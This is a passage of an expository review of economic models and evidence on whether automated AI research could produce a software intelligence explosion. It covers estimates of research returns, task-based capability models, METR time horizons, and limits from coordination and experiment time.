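The first adjustment accounts for improvements in the models' intelligence. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden ask how many times the number of copies of the old model would have to double to be equally useful. They chose 2 doublings, which lies between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

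The next step covers techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. The three steps after that lower the estimate. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and each increase in hardware scale gave them new algorithms to find. To account for the effect of scale, Davidson and Houlden used an OpenAI estimate of how quickly image recognition became more efficient at a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in the computer vision data they had started from.

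Davidson and Houlden gave their final estimate a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at first at about 60%. They treated equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely, which places 58% of the probability above 1, the threshold for acceleration. A range of the same proportional width centred on 0.9 instead of 1.2 would place 45% there. Since several of the adjustments are guesses, the evidence gives little reason to prefer one centre over the other. They write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

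They also assumed that returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches a limit. If returns start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for the whole distance is eleven orders of magnitude, so progress would stop accelerating after slightly less than two, though it would continue.

Their main result depends less on acceleration than one might expect. They gave a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year. They credit software with half of recent progress, so this would take six years of software progress in a year. Their model begins with a jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and their central guess is that software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. Returns of exactly 1 would then keep that speed constant, so a forecaster could reject the explosion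 and still expect the laboratory to make eight years of software progress in the first year.

### Estimates for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns for language models in two ways. When they measured research by the number of published papers, their central estimate was above 1 and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning.

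Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's growth from late 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models across the field grew about threefold a year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight among research inputs because it accounts for about that share of research spending. With these weights, the returns come to about 0.96.

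But this figure holds only if staff and computing power grow together. If only the number of researchers grows, only a third of the effect remains under the same assumptions. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

Davidson and Houlden adjusted their estimate for the same reason, but lowered it only from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead and kept their other adjustments in proportion, their central estimate would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2. The two groups disagree here about how much research depends on experiments, and a better description of the AI researchers would settle only part of that disagreement.

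Both of Ho and Whitfill's methods also miss research done elsewhere. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, and neither a count of language papers nor a count of OpenAI's staff includes that work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

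To measure research output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They conclude that more statistical analysis of the same data will not help much. They would prefer experiments, such as randomly giving researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

A year later the estimates were still close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Estimates like these are good evidence that the returns are neither tiny nor enormous, but they can't show whether the returns are above or below 1.

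### When other technologies join the loop

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months but not for a decade. In April 2026 Davidson and several co-authors published an economy-wide version of the model, in which AI is one sector. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a general theory of growth in which innovations in one technology help others, combined with feedback through the economy.

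The wider loop can matter because software and chip design can together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Suppose AI researchers work on both, with returns of 0.8 in software and 0.3 in chips. Each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.8 times and the chips' computing power doubles 0.3 times. The number of AI researchers depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.1 times, and acceleration requires more than one doubling.

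In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a group of laboratories that learn from one another can likewise pass the threshold even when none would alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher economic output can also pay for more computing power and data.

Returns below 1 in software are therefore evidence against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but much weaker evidence against acceleration in general. Each cycle of the wider loop would take longer, because a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips.

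### More workers of the same quality

In the basic model, the last AI researcher is exactly as clever as the first, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". In a similar complaint, Ho and Whitfill doubt that the number of AIs is what people care about, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Like Hanson's model, Jones's equation is limited because it implies that enough ordinary workers can match any mind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

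Davidson and Houlden convert smarter AI into extra copies, but this doesn't remove the limitation, because the conversion rate stays the same however intelligent the AI becomes. Their growth model doesn't divide gains among the number of copies, their speed and their capability, so to describe what their results might look like, they have to use a separate estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He guesses that a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better software as additional hardware, might give a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

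Ord nevertheless treats the model as a lower bound, because it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could also make themselves smarter. Leaving out a useful option makes the result too low, as it does in Hanson's forecasts.

Davidson and Houlden's own numbers support this argument, even without any gain in intelligence. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 copies of an AI, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple formula, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Speed helps more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. After that starting point, however, their model counts every improvement as more copies.

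That choice makes a large difference under their central settings, which put λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25 and attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. If efficiency gains go into more copies, the returns are 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.97 times as long as the last. If the gains could all go into faster thinking, there would be no penalty for duplication, so the returns would be 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the last. The AI researchers would be equally clever in both cases. In practice, the hardware limits how fast a single copy can run, so some of the gains would have to go into copies.

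The argument's weak point is that it assumes the model is right about identical researchers, since it compares the model only with a better-equipped version of itself. If some improvements are beyond any number of human-level researchers, a growing population of copies will get stuck where the equation predicts further progress, and the forecast will be too high.

Computer vision gives some reassurance about the early stages. From 2012 to 2022, efficiency doubled every nine months, and Erdil and colleagues' figures imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Over the decade, that is about 13 doublings of efficiency and nine of authors. Progress therefore continued through a several-hundredfold increase in researchers, who were presumably no cleverer at the end than at the start. But these researchers had different training and ideas. Copies of one AI may be more inclined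 to try the same things, in which case λ would be lower for them than for people.

The published estimates are also not lower bounds. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a factor of two for smarter AI. Their second estimate counts only the efficiency of running AI and gives returns of about 1 to 2, but it omits the three downward adjustments in their main calculation. Applying these in the same proportions would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

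If that is roughly right, better efficiency alone would not cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The lower bound would still be valid but almost useless to a forecaster, because an explosion would depend on how much is gained from smarter minds. Davidson and Houlden's calculation represents that gain as a factor of two, which they chose based on small experiments and studies of human workers.

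A lower bound on research work is also not a lower bound on intelligence. If a laboratory used every gain to run more copies, it could have a thousandfold labour explosion without its AI becoming any more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that including intelligence in the model could raise or lower the returns. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than an equal number of less intelligent ones, which would raise the returns. But if intelligence is the intended output of the research, that output has probably grown much more slowly than effective computing power, which would lower them. They found very little data on how intelligence translates into research.

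## Separating what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford at AI research, and that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli rejects both implications as implausible. A thousand students could clean data and run tests much faster than Radford, but that would help little if none of them had the idea for the first GPT model.

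The objection is stronger for AI than for people. A large enough crowd of students would probably include someone as good as Radford, but a million copies of one model all have the same abilities. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) also doubts that many AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability.

Tadepalli's solution is to divide research into tasks. Weak and strong AIs then differ in both the tasks they can do and how much work they do.

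### Research as a range of tasks

In the model, AI research consists of a continuous range of tasks, and progress requires all of them. A laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the work AI does per unit of computing power. The laboratory's AI labour, X, is efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, and is measured in human researchers. If X is 500, the chips can do as much work as 500 people, but only on tasks that AI can do.

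On a single task, human and AI labour add up, as they do in Hanson's model. To combine the tasks, Tadepalli uses a standard formula from economics:

R = [∫ w(i)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> di]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

Here R is research output, w(i) is the work that goes into task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, output depends only on the most neglected task. If σ is 1 or more, enough work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli assumes σ is between 0 and 1.

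An elasticity of 0.5 is the easiest to picture because the formula then works like average speed on a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 100 km/h and the other half instantly averages only 200 km/h. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's tasks instantly. The whole staff moves to the other half, which doubles the pace of work there, and the instant half doubles the average again, as it did for the driver. Output is then four times what the staff achieved alone, and more computing power cannot raise it further.

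Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which makes tasks slightly easier to substitute for one another. The same change then raises output about sixfold. In general, the most that the laboratory can produce with unlimited AI labour is

L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>.

If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, this cap is about 370 times the human level. The table shows the formula's results for smaller amounts of AI labour, as multiples of what the human staff would produce alone.

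| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the top row, the human tasks limit output, so a hundred times as much AI labour (from 10 to 1,000 times the staff) raises output by only about a third. In the column for 10 times the staff, AI labour is the limit, so raising capability from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing. Output in that column can't exceed the total of human and AI labour, which is 11 times the staff.

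Progress speeds up by less than these multiples because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Using Davidson and Houlden's central value for duplication, a sixfold rise in research output makes progress about three times as fast, and a 370-fold rise makes it about 35 times as fast.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) uses much the same factors for research in any field, from cancer drugs to software: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

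### Why neither kind of progress is enough

Tadepalli puts research output into Charles Jones's equation in place of the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>.

A is now the general level of AI technology, and raising it improves both efficiency and capability. AI labour grows in proportion to A<sup>η</sup>, while the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A<sup>−μ</sup>. For example, if η is 1 and μ is 0.5, quadrupling A quadruples AI labour and halves the human-only share.

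When the human-only share shrinks in this way, the cap on output grows in proportion to A<sup>μ/(1−σ)</sup>. Research output can't outgrow either the cap or the supply of AI labour for long, so in the long run it grows at the rate of the slower one. The growth rate of technology is δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>, which keeps rising only if R<sup>λ</sup> outgrows A<sup>β</sup>. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both

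λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are how many times the cap doubles.

Suppose efficiency returns are 2, capability returns are 0.5 and nobody duplicates work. Each time cumulative research doubles, AI labour quadruples, but the cap rises by only 41%. Progress may speed up for a while, but eventually the laboratory has more AI labour than it can use, and the people doing the human-only tasks set the pace. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 1.41 times as long as the last, because it needs twice as much work and the laboratory works only 1.41 times as fast. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some activities become much more productive, the ones that don't improve account for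 a growing share of the total cost.

If efficiency returns are 0.5 and capability returns are 2, the cap rises quickly, but AI labour grows by only 41% with each doubling and has to cover more and more tasks. Progress slows just as much. Because better efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, Tadepalli compares it to population growth in Charles Jones's theory.

These conditions describe only what happens eventually. If AI never learned to do more than 90% of the tasks, it would fail the capability condition, but research output could still rise 367-fold before levelling off. Conversely, a laboratory that barely meets both conditions may not notice an explosion for years. With efficiency returns of 1.07 and no duplication, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes nine months, the first ten take about six years, and the eleventh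 still takes almost six months.

Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought starts with AI that can already do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, AI approaches that point but never reaches it, and the result depends on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do shrinks. If AI could do every task, the cap would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, so the model would again describe a population of identical researchers. Tadepalli says that stage would need a different model.

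### Estimating the efficiency returns

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. Tadepalli therefore estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research.

For research, he uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 (a continuous rate of about 0.86). For efficiency, he wants to measure the cost of running an AI, since that determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The best evidence is how fast the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This evidence covers few models over a short period, so he gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three other measures.

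| Evidence | Growth of efficiency per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Dividing the weighted average of 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to sustain the pace.

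The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. The remaining changes produced only a 2.6-fold gain. One reason to take the low figure seriously is that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't keep making its training runs larger.

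Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient when a company discovers it and 4 times as efficient after the company has scaled up its training runs a thousandfold. Someone who counts the full factor of 4 will expect too much progress on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This depends on his guess about how companies measure progress, so he asks them to publish the data.

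Dropping the lowest estimate and keeping the other weights in the same proportions would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting growth in computing power for experiments as well as growth in staff would lower them to 0.80.

Tadepalli's estimate divides one growth rate by another, a quick method that gave 2.4 for Stockfish when a careful fit gave 0.83. The method needs a long period of steady growth, but the staff figures begin in late 2022, and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges that these periods don't match. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than his range.

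### Estimating the capability returns

Nobody outside the companies has a list showing which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the human-only share from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR uses time horizons to track AI progress, mainly on software and research tasks.

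Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled every 131 days from 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips wouldn't allow. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, gives software a larger role. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. A larger software share would raise the capability returns.

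Tadepalli estimates how much the human-only share of work shrinks as AI's horizon grows. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He also assumes that, above a certain length, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T<sup>−k</sup>. He estimates k at 1.31, so each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people do 40 of every 100 hours of work, they are left with about 16 after one doubling and 6.5 after two.

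The capability returns are

(k × software share × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × staff growth) = 3.45,

with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share to about 40% of what it was and raises the cap on output 11-fold. That looks like a comfortable margin, but it depends on two uncertain numbers, k and σ.

Tadepalli says nobody has estimated σ for this kind of work. He takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation by the research organisation Epoch AI and allows a range from 0 to 0.83. The cap on output depends heavily on the value of σ. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks, the cap is 10 times the human level when σ is 0 and about 760,000 times when σ is 0.83.

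He estimates k from the 96 METR test tasks whose lengths METR measured by timing people who completed them. His main estimate starts at four hours, and only 15 of the tasks took longer than that. If he starts at one hour instead, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52. Either this change or setting σ to 0 would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4, and both together would reduce them to about 0.5.

### Why 49% is not a probability

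Tadepalli combined these uncertainties in a simulation that drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, so Tadepalli considers efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

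The 49% is the share of draws that met the conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. That share depends on the ranges, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. For example, without the lowest efficiency estimate, the efficiency condition alone would hold in about 70% of draws instead of 56%.

The capability returns have the same problem. Their central estimate is 3.45, but the median draw is 2.01, because the central values of k and σ lie towards the favourable ends of their ranges. Someone who trusted the central values more would draw from narrower ranges, and the capability condition would fail less often.

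Every draw also assumes the model is right. The simulation can't include the chance that people and AI combine in some other way, or that AI research soon needs no people at all. The model leaves out a possible shortage of computing power for experiments, too.

The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure next. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. This ranking also depends on the ranges, but published estimates of efficiency growth do differ by more than a factor of ten.

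### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is roughly true on METR's tests, or time horizons would not be a useful measure, but it is much less true across different kinds of work. According to a January note by a lead researcher on METR's time-horizon work (METR, 2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen than for software and research tasks. In another company's test, the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly reflect how long it takes, did not predict whether the AI would succeed.

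AI research includes many kinds of work. An AI might be able to write a day's worth of code but not read a confusing graph that a person would understand in ten minutes. The model counts the ten-minute task as automated, so it underestimates the share of work that only humans can do. This matters for the growth of capability only if AI improves at different rates on different kinds of work, and nobody has measured that for AI research as a whole.

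Time horizons are also measured on unusually tidy tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that models did much worse on less structured tasks. METR rates tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. *Against the METR graph*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people who attempted them small and biased.

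The distribution of task lengths may be a more serious problem than task difficulty. Tadepalli needs to know how AI researchers divide their time between long and short tasks, but k mostly reflects how METR built its tests. The METR note says test designers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. Some tests have an eight-hour limit, and the longest task in Tadepalli's sample took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months, and the estimate includes no direct evidence about them.

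Tadepalli checked his figure against two other sets of tasks. Issues from open-source software projects gave 1.87, but the developers had been asked to choose issues that would take at most two hours, so few were long. Tasks from 44 occupations gave 1.34, using a slightly different method. It is reassuring that these figures aren't lower, but neither set shows how AI researchers spend their time.

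METR (2026) says in a March note that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. If every horizon were too long by the same percentage, the growth rate would be unchanged. But METR expects the largest error for the most capable models, which would make growth look faster than it was. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

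Even an accurate horizon might not show how much work AI takes over. Epoch AI asked why people still write most of their own emails if AI can do tasks that take an hour. The January METR note gives one possible reason. An AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. In that case, doubling the horizon would save people less than the 60% of remaining work that Tadepalli estimates.

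The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. If this work made up a fixed 5% of research, the human-only share would stop shrinking and there would be no explosion in Tadepalli's model. But at Tadepalli's central elasticity, research output could still reach about 2,200 times the human level, compared with only 20 times if the elasticity σ were 0. So even if Narayanan is right about the human bottleneck, he could be wrong that progress will remain gradual.

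Direct measurement would avoid most of these problems. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the results because the company published only the totals.

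Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody understands well how people and AI systems differ as researchers, so they would avoid the problem by measuring the overall effect of better AI on research without describing the tasks. That requires fewer assumptions but gives less warning of a bottleneck that has not yet appeared.

### Quality within a task

Dividing research into tasks only partly answers the objection about Radford. Within a task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. He admits his criticism of the standard model "still applies" here, but he finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

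That is reasonable for speeding up a piece of code, where many adequate attempts may be as good as one excellent attempt, but much less reasonable for choosing a research direction. If choosing a direction is one task and first-year students can do it at all, the model again implies that enough of them could replace Radford. The objection disappears only if the students can't do the task, and the model doesn't define how good a choice has to be to count as doing it.

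Under the same assumption, if an AI became far better than the best researchers at choosing directions, the model would record only more AI labour on that task. Its measure of capability, the share of human tasks that AI can do, would not rise. Tadepalli says the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. This could make the forecast too low, but the forecast could also be too high if the model counts large amounts of mediocre AI work as a substitute for good judgement.

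### Robots that can reach only the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a different limit on what large numbers of AI agents can do. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though they pick slowly. Robots are cheap and plentiful but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

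q e<sup>−(h + a)</sup> + (1 − q) e<sup>−h</sup>,

where q is the share within the robots' reach, and h and a measure how much picking people and robots have done.

Suppose robots can reach only the lowest 60 of 100 apples, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. Of the 50 that remain, 30 are low and 20 are high. The robots quickly pick the 30 low apples, but adding more robots doesn't help them reach the other 20. People then keep picking the same percentage of the remaining apples each year as before. The robots cause a single jump in progress, whereas models that treat AI as extra researchers predict a lasting acceleration.

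A second jump can't happen until the robots are taller. In AI research, the apples are improvements to AI, so picking them makes the next generation of robots taller. The process sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the robots' current reach. In terms of time horizons, each doubling has to produce improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon.

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on a small language model, and it tried about 700 changes in two days. About 20 of them helped, together cutting training time by about 11%. Most were small adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people had invented a new training method that cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Because these examples cover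 only the agents available at the time, they don't show how far later models can get.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such jumps can arise even without a limit on reach. Suppose two parts of an algorithm each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that part to zero, the whole algorithm would be only twice as efficient.

The two models differ in what limits progress. Cunningham and Shetty assume that a laboratory has enough robots to pick every apple within reach, so capability is the only limit. Tadepalli objects that this leaves out efficiency, which his estimates suggest is the more likely bottleneck. In his model, tasks also never run out, so more AI labour keeps producing more research, whereas robots can pick each apple only once.

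A laboratory could test this by doubling the number of agents on a problem its agents have already worked on for a long time. If the agents kept finding improvements, that would support Tadepalli's model. If they found almost nothing until a better model arrived, apple-picking would be the better description. The examples from early 2026 fit apple-picking better, but they involve narrow problems that people had already worked on heavily. Other parts of AI research may have many more easy improvements left.

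## Coordination, waiting time and computing power as limits on many copies

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell builds a growth model for Epoch AI on a difference between manufacturing and research. A factory can always double its output by doubling its staff, machines and materials, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if the new ones repeat the work of the old, because finding an idea twice is worth no more than finding it once.

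Jones's equation allows for duplicated work by making each extra researcher add less, but it sets no limit on the speed of progress. Suppose 100 researchers need a year to double the efficiency of their software, and doubling the staff makes progress 41% faster. According to the equation, about 280 billion researchers could do the same job in ten minutes.

Trammell finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He gives the example of a project to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, since engineers could then test many changes at once.

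He calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Usable research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can handle. If a laboratory can run a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000, the other 950,000 add nothing. Trammell thinks the technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has limited research more than coordination has. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

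His model has three cases. If the ceiling on usable effort rises at least as fast as available effort, the standard forecast still holds. If the ceiling rises more slowly than available effort but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

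Adding a ceiling to Jones's equation shows how much this can matter. In the table, the returns to software research are 2, nobody duplicates work, and the laboratory already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate.

| Usable researchers after each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 0.71 times |
| 1.7 times as many | 0.83 times |
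| 1.41 times as many | the same |
| 1.2 times as many | 1.18 times |

In the bottom row, progress slows even though returns of 2 would normally produce a rapid explosion. High returns are therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion in Trammell's model, but past growth rates can still be evidence against one if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown.

### Copies that share knowledge and blind spots

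The ceiling depends partly on the researchers. Copies of an AI don't need years of education before they can work together. They can start with the same knowledge and working notes, and exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But the copies also share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to fix this eventually because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and he thinks a team of AIs could become more varied than a human team.

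Experiments support both sides of this argument. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those from agents that shared experience but didn't have different roles. Easy communication was therefore more useful when the copies had different roles.

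Shared experience can even become a handicap. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better on the fourth, which involved research on a small language model. Their progress still levelled off when they were allowed to communicate. On one task where parallel agents did keep improving, a team whose members periodically discarded their working history finished 15% ahead of them.

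Coordination also takes time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every agent had to talk to every other, the share would have risen from 12% to 96%. If messages passed only up and down a reporting tree, it would have risen to 21%, and it would never exceed 24% however large the company grew. The measured 30% is much closer to the figure for the tree, which suggests that a good hierarchy can support far more agents than one would expect from counting possible conversations.

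The same organisation did not suit every model. The trained model did better as a company than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests. Two other models, one of which had the same base model as the trained one, did worse as a company on 12 of the 16. The ability to work in a group therefore came partly from training, and a forecaster who knew only the number of agents and the organisation's rules could not have told whether adding agents would help.

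The benefit of adding specialists also depends on the type of work. Zarov and colleagues found that doubling the number of specialists was associated with about 58% more lines of code on open-ended tasks, but only 24% more on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. AI research is mostly open-ended, so this mildly favors large teams. However, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the calculation leaves out the chief executive, which makes the benefit of adding specialists look smaller than it is.

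Much larger groups can still make progress. In *Agensh* (2026), AI agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The smaller gains suggest that performance is nearing a limit, but the remaining tests may also be harder to pass.

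The computation needed to organise a group also varies widely between systems. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a research system whose coordinator used at most 0.51% of all tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in a rival system. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens used per agent fell as a group grew, then levelled off and finally rose. Better organisation should change the group size at which this number starts to rise, which is the quantity Trammell's model requires.

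He proposes to measure it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem for a fixed period, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The experimenters would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Trammell warns that the experiment has to separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from the effect of improvements getting harder to find. One way would be to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score, since they would all have solved an equally hard problem.

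### Waiting for the next generation

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for their experiments. A training run is partly a sequence of computations in which each step needs the result of an earlier one. More chips allow more runs at once, but Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time the sequence takes.

Ord shows that this kind of delay, which the usual equations ignore, changes the mathematics of an explosion. He calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose each AI builds a successor whose ability equals the builder's ability plus its square. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a generation takes a month, ability passes three million after five months but remains finite at every later date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>,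 reaches infinity after one month.

Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the nth generation and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the ability it adds. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when

T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … has a finite total, and ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … grows without limit.

Each generation adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can reach infinity only after infinitely many generations. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total. If they do, and the gains in ability add up without limit, ability passes every finite level within that time.

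Generation times therefore have to approach zero, and they have to do so quickly enough.

| Generation times in months | Total for 10 generations | Total for 1,000 | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 120 | 12,000 | no limit |
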